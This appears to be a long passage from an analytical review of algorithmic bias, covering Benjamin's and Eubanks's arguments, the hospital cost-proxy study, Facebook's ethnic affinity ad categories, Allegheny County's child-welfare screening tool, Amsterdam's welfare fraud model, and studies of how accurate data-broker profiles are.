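Benjamin gives a chapter to each of four forms of the New Jim Code. One of these, engineered inequity, covers systems that rank people outright. *Engineered Inequity* (Benjamin, 2019) opens with Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies. The software had learned from photographs that people had labelled, and all but six of its 44 winners were white. Benjamin does not give the racial make-up of the entrants, so the count cannot show how strong the bias was. The contest was also not colour-blind, because its designers had programmed the software to assess skin colour and ethnicity, among other things.

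Default discrimination happens when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In *Default Discrimination*, Benjamin (2019) gives the example of Google Maps telling a driver in Brooklyn to turn onto "Malcolm Ten Boulevard" because the software read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. A more serious example is the scores that American courts and parole boards use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The questionnaire behind the scores asks about a person's criminal record, schooling, jobs, money and neighbourhood, but not about race. Benjamin argues that racism has shaped all of these, so the score partly measures how much racism a person has experienced. In one Florida county, ProPublica journalists found that the formula wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

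Coded exposure concerns whom a technology fails to detect and whom it is used to watch too closely. Benjamin (2019) writes that being viewed can itself put a person at risk. Earlier in the book, Benjamin contrasts a hotel soap dispenser with police facial recognition. The dispenser's infrared sensor needed light to bounce back from the user's hand, and because dark skin absorbs more of the light, a Black guest got no soap. Police facial recognition makes Black people conspicuous when they would like privacy.

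Technological benevolence refers to products that people promote as a cure for bias or cruelty but that preserve inequality in another form. Benjamin mentions ankle monitors, which reformers favour as a more humane alternative to prison, and crime-prediction software, which they hope will be more objective than a judge.

Default discrimination matters most for platforms, since few of them report holding data on race.

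### How other data stand in for race

Benjamin writes that geography is a reliable proxy for race in a country as segregated as the United States. One company charged more for tutoring for the SAT, a college entrance exam, in neighbourhoods with many Asian residents, and it needed only a customer's postcode. Benjamin also points out that names carry racial information. Netflix uses viewing and search histories to help it predict who will click on a poster showing a film's Black supporting actors, so it does not have to ask viewers their race.

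Some firms sell this kind of sorting openly. Benjamin describes a company she calls Diversity, Inc., whose software helps clients tailor marketing to more than 150 ethnic groups. If a client wants a group not on the list, the company will "build" it. Its research director asked Benjamin whether she would want to see a white man with a gun in a Facebook advertisement. Benjamin, who lost her sister-in-law in a mass shooting, concedes the point, but she worries that the same filtering can also steer housing advertisements away from her.

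An invented example shows how a proxy works. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a loan, and the two groups are equally creditworthy. In the past, prejudiced staff looked only at race and offered loans to 60 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points. An engineer deletes race from the records and trains a model to predict who gets an offer.

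If the records held nothing else, the model would give everyone the same score, 40 percent, and the gap would disappear. But they also include postcodes, and 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white applicants live in the south of the city. The staff made offers to 28 percent of all applicants from the south and 52 percent of those from the north. A model that learns these rates will give Black applicants an average score of about 33 percent and white applicants about 47 percent, so using postcode alone restores more than a third of the gap.

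Suppose also that in both halves of the city, 90 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants visit a certain news site. With this browsing data, the model can separate applicants into four groups, visitors and non-visitors in each half of the city.

| Postcode and browsing | Black applicants | White applicants | Past offers | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, visits the site | 720 | 20 | 156 | 21% |
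| South, does not visit | 80 | 180 | 124 | 48% |
| North, visits the site | 180 | 80 | 84 | 32% |
| North, does not visit | 20 | 720 | 436 | 59% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 40% |

The average score is now 26 percent for Black applicants and 54 percent for white ones, so two ordinary facts are enough to restore 28 points of the original 40-point gap. The final decision can widen it further. If the lender makes offers to the 1,000 people with the highest scores, 90 percent of the white applicants and 10 percent of the Black ones will get an offer, a wider gap than the prejudiced staff produced. The lender could discover this only by comparing the results by race, which requires the information that the engineer deleted.

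The example works only if the inputs track race and the outcome the model learns to predict differs by race. If the staff had treated everyone alike, postcode and browsing would still have revealed a good deal about race, but the scores would have been equal across races. An engineer can therefore address the problem by removing proxies or by choosing a different outcome to predict. Removing proxies is hard when a platform's model has thousands of inputs.

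### When spending stands in for illness

The best evidence on the choice of outcome comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that hospitals use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. Outsiders can rarely inspect these systems, but the researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

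The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated this figure as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically for the programme, and others above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor to be considered for it.

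The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races, but they understated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients. Among patients at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure and blood tests confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because American health care spends less on Black patients, who cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, mistrust of the medical system and discrimination by doctors.

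To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The new models they trained on the hospital's data did not reach that figure. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group chosen by the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent of the group chosen by the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the group chosen by cost.

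Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, again without using race. It cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, and they planned to build the improvement into a later release.

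### Does the repair count against Benjamin?

Benjamin's commentary on the study, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, appeared in the same issue of *Science*. She praises the researchers for showing how a seemingly harmless choice can have life-threatening results, but objects to some of their language. In her view, Black patients "are valued less" more than they "cost less", and the problem is medicine's untrustworthiness rather than their lack of trust. She argues that the original tool might have worked equally well for everyone if institutions valued Black people more.

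The study supports her main claim about as well as one case can. Sensible people left race out, made a choice standard in their industry and built a tool that favoured white patients. The study also shows that accuracy doesn't rule out discrimination, because the better the software predicted spending, the more closely it reproduced the spending gap.

Benjamin writes that "the road to inequity is paved with technical fixes", but the repair was a technical fix, and it removed most of the measured bias without any wider social change. It therefore counts against anyone who cites her to show that such systems must discriminate. Benjamin herself, in *Engineered Inequity*, answers "not necessarily" to the question of whether every form of prediction or personalisation has racist effects. According to CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*, she holds that technologies can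 be improved but are not the ultimate solution to structural racism. The hospital case fits that view, since the new model would send more Black patients to the programme but would leave the $1,801 difference in spending unchanged.

The same repair would be harder for a platform. Its models often predict clicks as a proxy for interest, much as spending was a proxy for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare spending with blood tests, but no similar test shows whether a user would have wanted to see a job advertisement.

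### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories

Facebook did not ask users their race, but between 2016 and 2020 American advertisers could choose among three "ethnic affinity" groups: African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. According to Phan and Wark, the company assigned people to these groups based on how they used the site, whom they interacted with and what they liked. Facebook's account was that users in the African American group had shown only an interest in African American content and might be of any race. So an advertiser who excluded the group would still reach some Black users and would shut out some white fans of Black musicians.

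The categories had good uses, such as advertising a hair product to the Black women it was made for. But advertisers could just as easily use them to exclude a group. In autumn 2016 ProPublica's journalists paid for a test advertisement about housing. As Nautilus recounts, they aimed it at people likely to move house and excluded users with African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it right away, although American law has banned racial discrimination in housing advertisements since 1968. Facebook had also put the menu under "demographics", which undermined its claim that the groups were only about interests.

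The company then barred housing, credit and job advertisers from using the ethnic affinity categories. Benjamin notes that when ProPublica tested the system again in November 2017, Facebook was still approving advertisements that excluded African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. She concludes that neither a federal law nor a company policy is enough by itself. Facebook announced the end of the categories in August 2020, after years of lawsuits and press reports.

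Phan and Wark argue that platforms still sort people by race without racial labels. A platform can tailor its service to one user only by comparing her with others, so it has to group similar people together. Tastes and ways of speaking often correlate with race, so the groups will too. The loan example shows that this can happen, but also that the effect depends on what the model predicts, which Phan and Wark do not specify. How much racial sorting remains has to be measured, as in the later audits of audience tools stripped of protected traits. Removing the label still helped, because a landlord could no longer exclude Black users by picking their group from a menu.

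### One phrase for many causes

Some critics reject the idea that technology can be racist. The linguist John McWhorter argued in Time in 2016 that machines cannot be racist because they have neither brains nor intentions. Google's photo software had tagged Black people as gorillas, but nobody at Google, he wrote, had giggled while programming it to do so. Benjamin replies that scholars of race have long rejected intent as the test. An insurance clerk who feeds credit scores into a formula may perpetuate old injustices while "just doing her job". American law is partly consistent with Benjamin's view, since disparate impact does not require intent. The disagreement is partly about the word "racist", but the hospital's patients were worse off whether or not the word applies.

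A more serious objection is that the New Jim Code lumps together failures with different causes. The soap dispenser had an unsuitable sensor, Beauty AI learned from skewed examples or skewed judgements, the hospital software predicted the wrong thing, and Facebook gave advertisers a menu that let them discriminate on purpose. Each needs a different remedy. A better sensor, for example, would not stop a landlord from discriminating through Facebook's menu. Benjamin's commentary blurs these differences. She correctly says that the hospital software used cost as a proxy for health needs, but later calls cost a proxy for race. The distinction matters because choosing a better proxy for illness helped those patients, while deleting a proxy for race might not have.

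Benjamin deliberately groups such cases, asking readers to "hold off on drawing too many bright lines" between trivial and serious failures, because looking at them together shows who decides what to build and whose problems go unnoticed. A technical account of the soap dispenser explains why it didn't respond to dark skin, but not why the problem got through development and testing. The same question applies to the hospital software, whose bias came to light only when outsiders compared patients by race. Grouping the cases gives a good reason to test every system on the people it might fail, but an engineer can't learn from it which part to change.

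The book's evidence is also uneven. Alongside the audits and court records, Benjamin draws on viral videos and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. *Discriminatory data*, a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, notes that she means to question the usual distinction between evidence and anecdote. An anecdote can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to look for, as the soap dispenser did, but showing how many people are affected requires a count like the one in the hospital study.

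## What do Eubanks's welfare cases show, and do they apply to platforms?

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the State University of New York, is concerned mainly with poverty. In the nineteenth century, American officials often sent poor people to poorhouses. Eubanks argues that databases and scoring systems now watch and contain the poor as poorhouses did, and she calls them the "digital poorhouse". A review of her book *Automating Inequality* describes her thesis in stronger terms, as the claim that American policy has often treated poverty as a crime and that computers make such policy harder to escape and more brutal. The book's three cases involve very different amounts of profiling.

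### Indiana and Los Angeles

In 2006 Indiana hired IBM and a partner company to automate applications for food stamps, cash benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Eubanks told NPR that the state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. Governor Mitch Daniels had promoted the contract by citing two caseworkers who helped recipients defraud the state of about $8,000.

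The new system treated any mistake in an application as a "failure to cooperate", according to Macmillan's summary of *Automating Inequality*, so a family could lose its benefits over a slip on a form. In three years the state issued a million denials, 54 percent more than in the previous three. The Nation reports that a deaf woman said at a town-hall meeting that call-centre staff did not understand the relay service she used for phone calls and told her to get help. Daniels eventually admitted that the experiment had failed and cancelled the contract.

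The 54 percent increase in denials doesn't show how many were wrong. Applications rise in a recession, and denials can rise with them even if officials deny the same share of applications. But the recession and looser federal rules on food stamps should also have made more people eligible, and the governor's own verdict supports Eubanks.

Indiana's system did not profile anyone, though, because it neither inferred traits nor predicted behaviour. It failed because its rules were strict and the people who could have corrected mistakes had been removed. The closest parallel on a platform is an automatic account suspension that no human will review, rather than a user being placed in the wrong advertising segment.

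In Los Angeles, outreach workers survey homeless people about their health and circumstances, and software uses the answers to rank tens of thousands of them by vulnerability. The ranking determines who is first in line for housing, but there is far too little housing for them all. A perfectly accurate score would put the right people first but would not increase the number housed. Eubanks mostly objects to the shortage, and to asking people for intimate information when most of them will get nothing in return.

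### A score for families

The third case is the closest to what platforms do. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child mistreatment. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse. Staff called screeners decide whether to investigate the other reports, which are mostly of neglect and made up 79 percent of the total in 2017. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

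According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version of the tool used more than 100 facts about each child and the adults involved. They came from 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and bookings at the county jail. A statistical model weighted these facts and gave each child a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. In most households with a score of 18 or more, the software recommends an investigation by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate.

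The model cannot learn to predict maltreatment itself, because nobody has a complete record of which children suffer it. The first version instead predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the family again within two years if it did not. Eubanks objects that these are proxies for harm to a child. Both measure what other people do about a family, and a neighbour with a grudge can easily make a second call.

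The county replied that both outcomes were reasonably independent of its own staff, since judges decide on removals after hearing lawyers for all sides, and most reports come from outside the agency. But it dropped repeat reports from the second version of its model, conceding Eubanks's point about one of the two proxies. Its *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that high scores on that measure "could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect".

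Neglect cannot be measured directly, so the county's researchers checked the scores against hospital records. Among children with the highest removal score, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. The risk was about 21 times higher, which suggests that the score is related to actual harm. Still, more than 99 percent of children with the highest score had no such visit.

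### Who is in the data?

Eubanks's main objection is that the county has more data on families who use public services. It has a record of a parent's treatment at a public drug clinic, for example, but not of treatment a parent pays for privately. Youth Today's *Pittsburgh misuses big data to target poor children for foster care* (2018), a critic's column, repeats her count that a quarter of the variables measure poverty directly. Another quarter record contact with the child welfare and juvenile justice systems. If using services raises a family's score, asking for help makes an investigation more likely. Social workers and other professionals who must by law report suspected abuse then see more of the family and may find something to report.

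In a public reply to the county, Eubanks (2018) quotes its head of data analysis, Erin Dalton: "We definitely oversample the poor. All of the data systems we have are biased." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children. Eubanks also infers from the county's figures that using public services raises the scores of 55 percent of families, which leaves 45 percent whose scores do not rise.

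The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the database held more than 640 million records on about a million people, in a county of 1.2 million, including information from the largest public school districts. It must therefore include many better-off residents, though the county knows less about them than about poor residents.

The county's defence is that screeners were already making these decisions, with the same records and too little time to read them. Before the county adopted the tool, they turned away one in four of the children whom the model would have picked for investigation. They also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1 percent led to foster care. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county agreed with the ethicists it had consulted that not using a more accurate tool would also raise ethical problems.

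Eubanks answers that the county dismissed 30 percent of the highest-risk cases as baseless, which she considers far too many when a score can trigger an investigation. That figure should be judged by whether the tool does better than screeners did without it, which requires knowing how often the investigations they chose turned out to be baseless.

### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

Over half of the reports in Allegheny involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of residents are Black, so most later research has been about race. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared screeners' actual decisions with those that would have resulted from using the score alone.

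| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The score alone would have produced a gap more than twice as wide as the one screeners produced with its help. Some screeners disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores, and found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the tool depended on a family's race.

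It is much less clear whether the score or the screeners were more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it. When they repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county, the score alone was 2 points less accurate, and they withdrew their original conclusion.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026), the newest study, is more favourable to the tool. It covers 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points, and cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7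 points, or nearly half. Wrongful investigations and missed cases became less common for both races.

Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. They also use whether a removal followed to judge if a decision was mistaken, and critics distrust that proxy. Their method attributes to the tool the effects of any other change at the time that affected Black and white families differently. For removals, they could partly check for this using abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score, and the result held.

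These findings are compatible. Black families have higher scores on average, so following the score mechanically would widen the gap. But even among families with the same score, screeners had been about 6 percentage points more likely to investigate if a child was Black, and the tool roughly halved that difference. A skewed score can therefore make decisions fairer if the people using it had been treating similar families differently. The two teams disagree more about the size of the improvement. Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap barely changed, but they counted children instead of reports, covered fewer years and did not adjust for differences between cases.

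The county's commissioned evaluators were more cautious. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) found that after the county introduced the tool, investigations more often led to further action or were followed by another report. They counted this as an improvement in accuracy, but the improvement partly faded, and it faded faster for Black children. The tool and the policies introduced with it also halted a decline in the rate of investigations, with a larger effect for Black children. In their second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) found that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared, though they could not fully separate the tool's effect from that of new policies or the pandemic.

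*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment elsewhere that avoids that problem by randomizing child protection workers' access to a similar score. Access reduced hospital visits for child injuries and seems to have narrowed racial gaps in investigations, especially among low-risk children. But only 4 percent of the children in the experiment were Black, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

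The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool's design more than its effects. For their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, they had access to the model's weights, which the county had refused to give Eubanks. They found that the policy of using a household's highest score would label 33 percent of Black households "high risk", compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors object in particular to variables that record whether someone has *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. Families can do nothing to remove such a record, and at least one of the benefits variables applied to 97 percent of Black households and 80 percent of others.

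These permanent marks added almost nothing to the predictions. When the auditors retrained the model without them, its accuracy score fell from 0.739 to 0.737. This score is the probability that the model ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not, and random ranking would score 0.5. Dropping the variables also did little to narrow the racial gap in recommended investigations, which shrank from 17.4 to 15.6 points in reports naming at least five people. As in the loan example, other variables presumably carried much of the same information.

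The auditors used reports from 2010 to 2014 and a version of the model that the county has since replaced. They examined the model's recommendations, while Rittenhouse and colleagues measured what screeners did after seeing the score. That explains much of the disagreement. The dispute is also about values. The ACLU regards removals as decisions by a biased system, so it doubts any measure of accuracy that treats those decisions as correct.

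Most of this research compares Black families with white ones, so it does not settle Eubanks's complaint about class. If the tool led screeners to treat poor Black and poor white families alike by investigating more of the white ones, the racial gap would narrow, but poor families as a whole would face more scrutiny.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Over six years, the Dutch national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud, after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists unusual access to the model, and they published the results in 2025 in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create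 Fair Welfare AI*.

Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by whether the model wrongly flagged the same share of people in each group. It also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few governments do.

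The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave those from non-Western applicants less weight and those from Western applicants more. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. In tests, the gap almost disappeared. The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023.

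| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The bias had reversed, and women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved a check. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 on consultants.

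Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces part of the failure to the training data. More than half of the past cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such cases will flag too many people, though a higher cut-off could have fixed that. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because among 1,600 applications, few people in each group were wrongly flagged. The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a side effect the city had not looked for.

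Smart Check is good evidence that removing sensitive traits and passing a bias test do not guarantee fair results in use. It is weaker evidence that such a model cannot be fixed. The project's manager wanted another year to refine the model, and the hospital software shows that a correction can succeed. Stopping the pilot did not end the bias, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

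A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Better engineering cannot answer this objection. O'Sullivan (2026) similarly argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that a system can have equal error rates for every group and still be predatory if its purpose is to punish.

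### What carries over to platforms

A parent who needs food stamps has to give the state the information it asks for, while nobody has to use TikTok. The Youth Today column draws this contrast with Facebook: "the poor have no choice." The difference is real but limited, because advertisers' code tracks people across the web, and someone looking for a job or a flat may have to use the sites that list them.

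The consequences of errors differ more. A wrong score in Allegheny can lead to a family being investigated or leave a child in danger, while a wrong "dog owner" label only wastes an advertisement. Eubanks's cases are more relevant to advertisements for jobs, housing and credit, where missing an offer can harm people.

Families in Allegheny have some protection against a bad score. A supervisor can overrule it, the investigator who visits the home never sees it, and only a court can order a child's removal. But families cannot contest the score itself, and the ACLU notes that many do not know it exists. A platform user who never saw a job advertisement is worse off in one respect, because she has no decision to appeal. O'Sullivan makes the same point about hiring software, where the burden of proof falls on the person with the least information.

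Platforms also lack the county's screeners, since ad delivery normally works without a person reviewing each decision. If its predictions are skewed, nobody will notice that a particular user's score mostly reflects her poverty. The county can fairly object that the 17.9-point gap is hypothetical because its score was never meant to be used alone, but platforms normally can't make that objection about ad delivery.

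The greatest difference is that public agencies have the most data on people who depend on them, while companies have the most on people who spend money and leave long digital trails. In Allegheny, the agencies' data brings the poor extra suspicion. Commercial profiles, however, tend to be less accurate for poorer consumers. The central mechanism in Eubanks's argument, too much information about the poor, therefore does not apply to platforms, which may even have too little.

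Sparse data about someone can protect or harm her, depending on what the profile is for. A payday lender looking for people short of money will miss some of those with sparse profiles, which is to their advantage, but the same people may also not be shown an employer's job advertisement. O'Sullivan adds that a company may treat having little data online as a warning sign, when it may only mean that someone is old or poor, or prefers to stay offline.

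## How accurate are the profiles?

To check a profile, researchers need people whose traits they already know. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested labels from 19 data brokers against the age, sex and interests that members of survey panels had stated. A broker typically infers its labels from the websites that a browser visits and attaches them to a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. For example, someone who reads about make-up may get the label "female".

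The researchers ran three tests in 2016. In the first, six companies that use software to buy advertising space each ran a charity campaign in Australia, with instructions to show 100,000 advertisements to men aged 25 to 54. The companies chose the data and the websites. On average, 59 percent of the advertisements reached such men, according to the measurement firm Nielsen. The best company reached 72 percent and the worst 40 percent. The other two tests did not use the buying software and compared the brokers' labels directly with what panel members had said about themselves.

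| Label | Precision | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25 to 54 (campaign run by software) | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 (brokers' labels alone) | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Men | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
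| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

It is uncertain whether the brokers' "male" labels are less accurate than random selection, which would give a lift of 1, though people often repeat that they are. The base rates describe internet users or the general population, and Neumann and colleagues do not give the sex ratio of their panel. If 60 percent of its members were women, random "male" labels would be right 40 percent of the time, and the brokers' 42.3 percent would be slightly better than chance. One broker's "male" labels were right only 25.7 percent of the time. Even worthless data should score about 50 percent in a panel that is half men, so a surplus of women is a more likely explanation than a broker that systematically mislabeled women as men.

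The 24.4 percent accuracy figure for men aged 25 to 54 is also a problem because in most cases the researchers could check only labels for men aged 25 to 44. By the researchers' own base rates, men aged 25 to 44 make up about 18 percent of internet users, so the labels were more accurate than chance but still wrong about three times in four.

The interest segments look much better, partly because the test was easy to pass. Anyone who wanted to travel at least once, for work or pleasure, counted as interested in travel. The base rate of 56 percent, however, is the share of Australians with a passport. If 70 percent of the panel met the looser definition, the travel label was barely more accurate than picking panel members at random.

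Profiles are inaccurate partly because a cookie identifies a browser, not a person. "Male" labels were right for 51.4 percent of panel members in households without children but only 37.2 percent in households with them. Neumann and colleagues attribute the gap to families sharing devices, but it could also arise if the parents on the panel were mostly mothers.

Even when targeting more than doubles the hit rate, it may not be worth the price to advertisers. The researchers estimate that 1,000 ordinary banner advertisements cost $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without. At the hit rates in the first test, showing 1,000 advertisements to men in the target group would cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without. For video, where the advertising space itself costs much more, targeting would cut that cost from about $45 to $32.

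Brokers do not seem to have improved since. Nico Neumann said in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* that many brokers' profiles were no better in 2024 than eight years earlier, though the article gives no new figures. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising company, had seen the same person in one segment of likely Republican donors and another of likely Democratic donors. The article suggests that profiles stay inaccurate because a broker can sell a person's data more often if she is in more segments, and its customers can rarely check whether she belongs in them. Buyers could correct some of this market fault by testing the labels before paying.

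Location data are an exception because a phone measures its position, so a broker has less to guess. An advertising-fraud researcher told The Record that such data were accurate enough to expose both a Catholic priest and women who had visited reproductive health clinics.

### Whose profiles are wrong?

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 brokers and found that people with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and to have an accurate one. Race, gender, occupation and household type often mattered too, though this varied by country. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so an advertiser could not solve the problem by switching brokers. Klein, in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*, reports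 that paying more would not help either, because the researchers found no correlation between price and accuracy.

Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, suggests two causes. Poorer people leave fewer traces, since they own fewer devices and many have jobs that restrict phone use. The traces they do leave are harder to link, because brokers match records by postal address, email address or phone number, and the poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters. Phone companies reassign almost 35 million American numbers a year, which can lead a broker to merge two strangers' records into one profile. Tucker presents the link between changed numbers and poverty as likely rather than proven.

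Brokers often have no label at all for a person. Tucker notes that the 2019 study covered about 35,000 panel members, but the number of gender labels available to check ranged from 14,342 for one broker to 346 for another. These gaps may reassure people who worry that data brokers know everything about everyone, though they are less reassuring for anyone who needs a company to recognise them.

The clearest figures by race come from *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker’s Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022). Until April 2021, the data broker Experian sold a service that added facts to a customer's list of names and addresses. The researchers sent Experian the names and addresses of 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers from four racial and ethnic groups, and bought their ages. They checked these against the ages published by the state, which voters can face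 prosecution for misreporting, and counted an age as correct if it was within a year.

| Voters | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Poverty widened the gap. Experian had the correct age for 67 percent of white voters in the least poor postcodes and 45 percent of Hispanic voters in the poorest. Poverty did not explain all of the gap, because racial differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and local poverty. They report that being Hispanic raised the risk of a wrong or missing age by 83 percent, but that figure is the increase in the odds. For a man of average age in an area with average poverty, their model implies a risk of 40 percent if he is white and about 55 percent if he is Hispanic.

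The study covers one broker in one state, and Experian was looking people up in its records more than inferring anything from their behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the company's identity checks, which can affect access to services, use the same data, but they could not test this. Their sample probably makes Experian's records look better than they are, because people who are not on the electoral roll are likely to be harder to find in other records too.

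This evidence gives stronger support to the claim that profiling errors fall unequally than to the claim that profiling must be inaccurate. The same methods worked better for some people than for others, and accuracy varied with how much data the brokers had and how well they could link it.

### Platforms' lists of interests

Large platforms have an advantage over brokers because their users log in, but they still assign many interests that users do not recognise. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) collected the interest profiles of 220 people in the United States and Pakistan from Google, Facebook and the brokers BlueKai and eXelate. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person and eXelate nine. Each participant rated 20 interests from their own profiles, excluding BlueKai's for technical reasons. Participants were strongly interested in only 27 percent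 of the items they rated.

Two companies' profiles of the same user also typically overlapped by a quarter or less, except that Facebook's long lists included most of the interests the other companies listed. This low overlap does not prove that either profile was wrong, because most people have more interests than a short list can hold.

North Carolina State University's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* describes experiments that help explain the errors. Researchers opened 14 Facebook accounts and controlled everything the accounts did. Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to record an interest in its subject. The system also seemed to ignore context, so a user who posted that she disliked green cheese might start to see advertisements for it. About 33 percent of the interests in the test accounts were wrong or irrelevant. When the researchers asked 146 real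 users about their own profiles, the figure was 29 percent.

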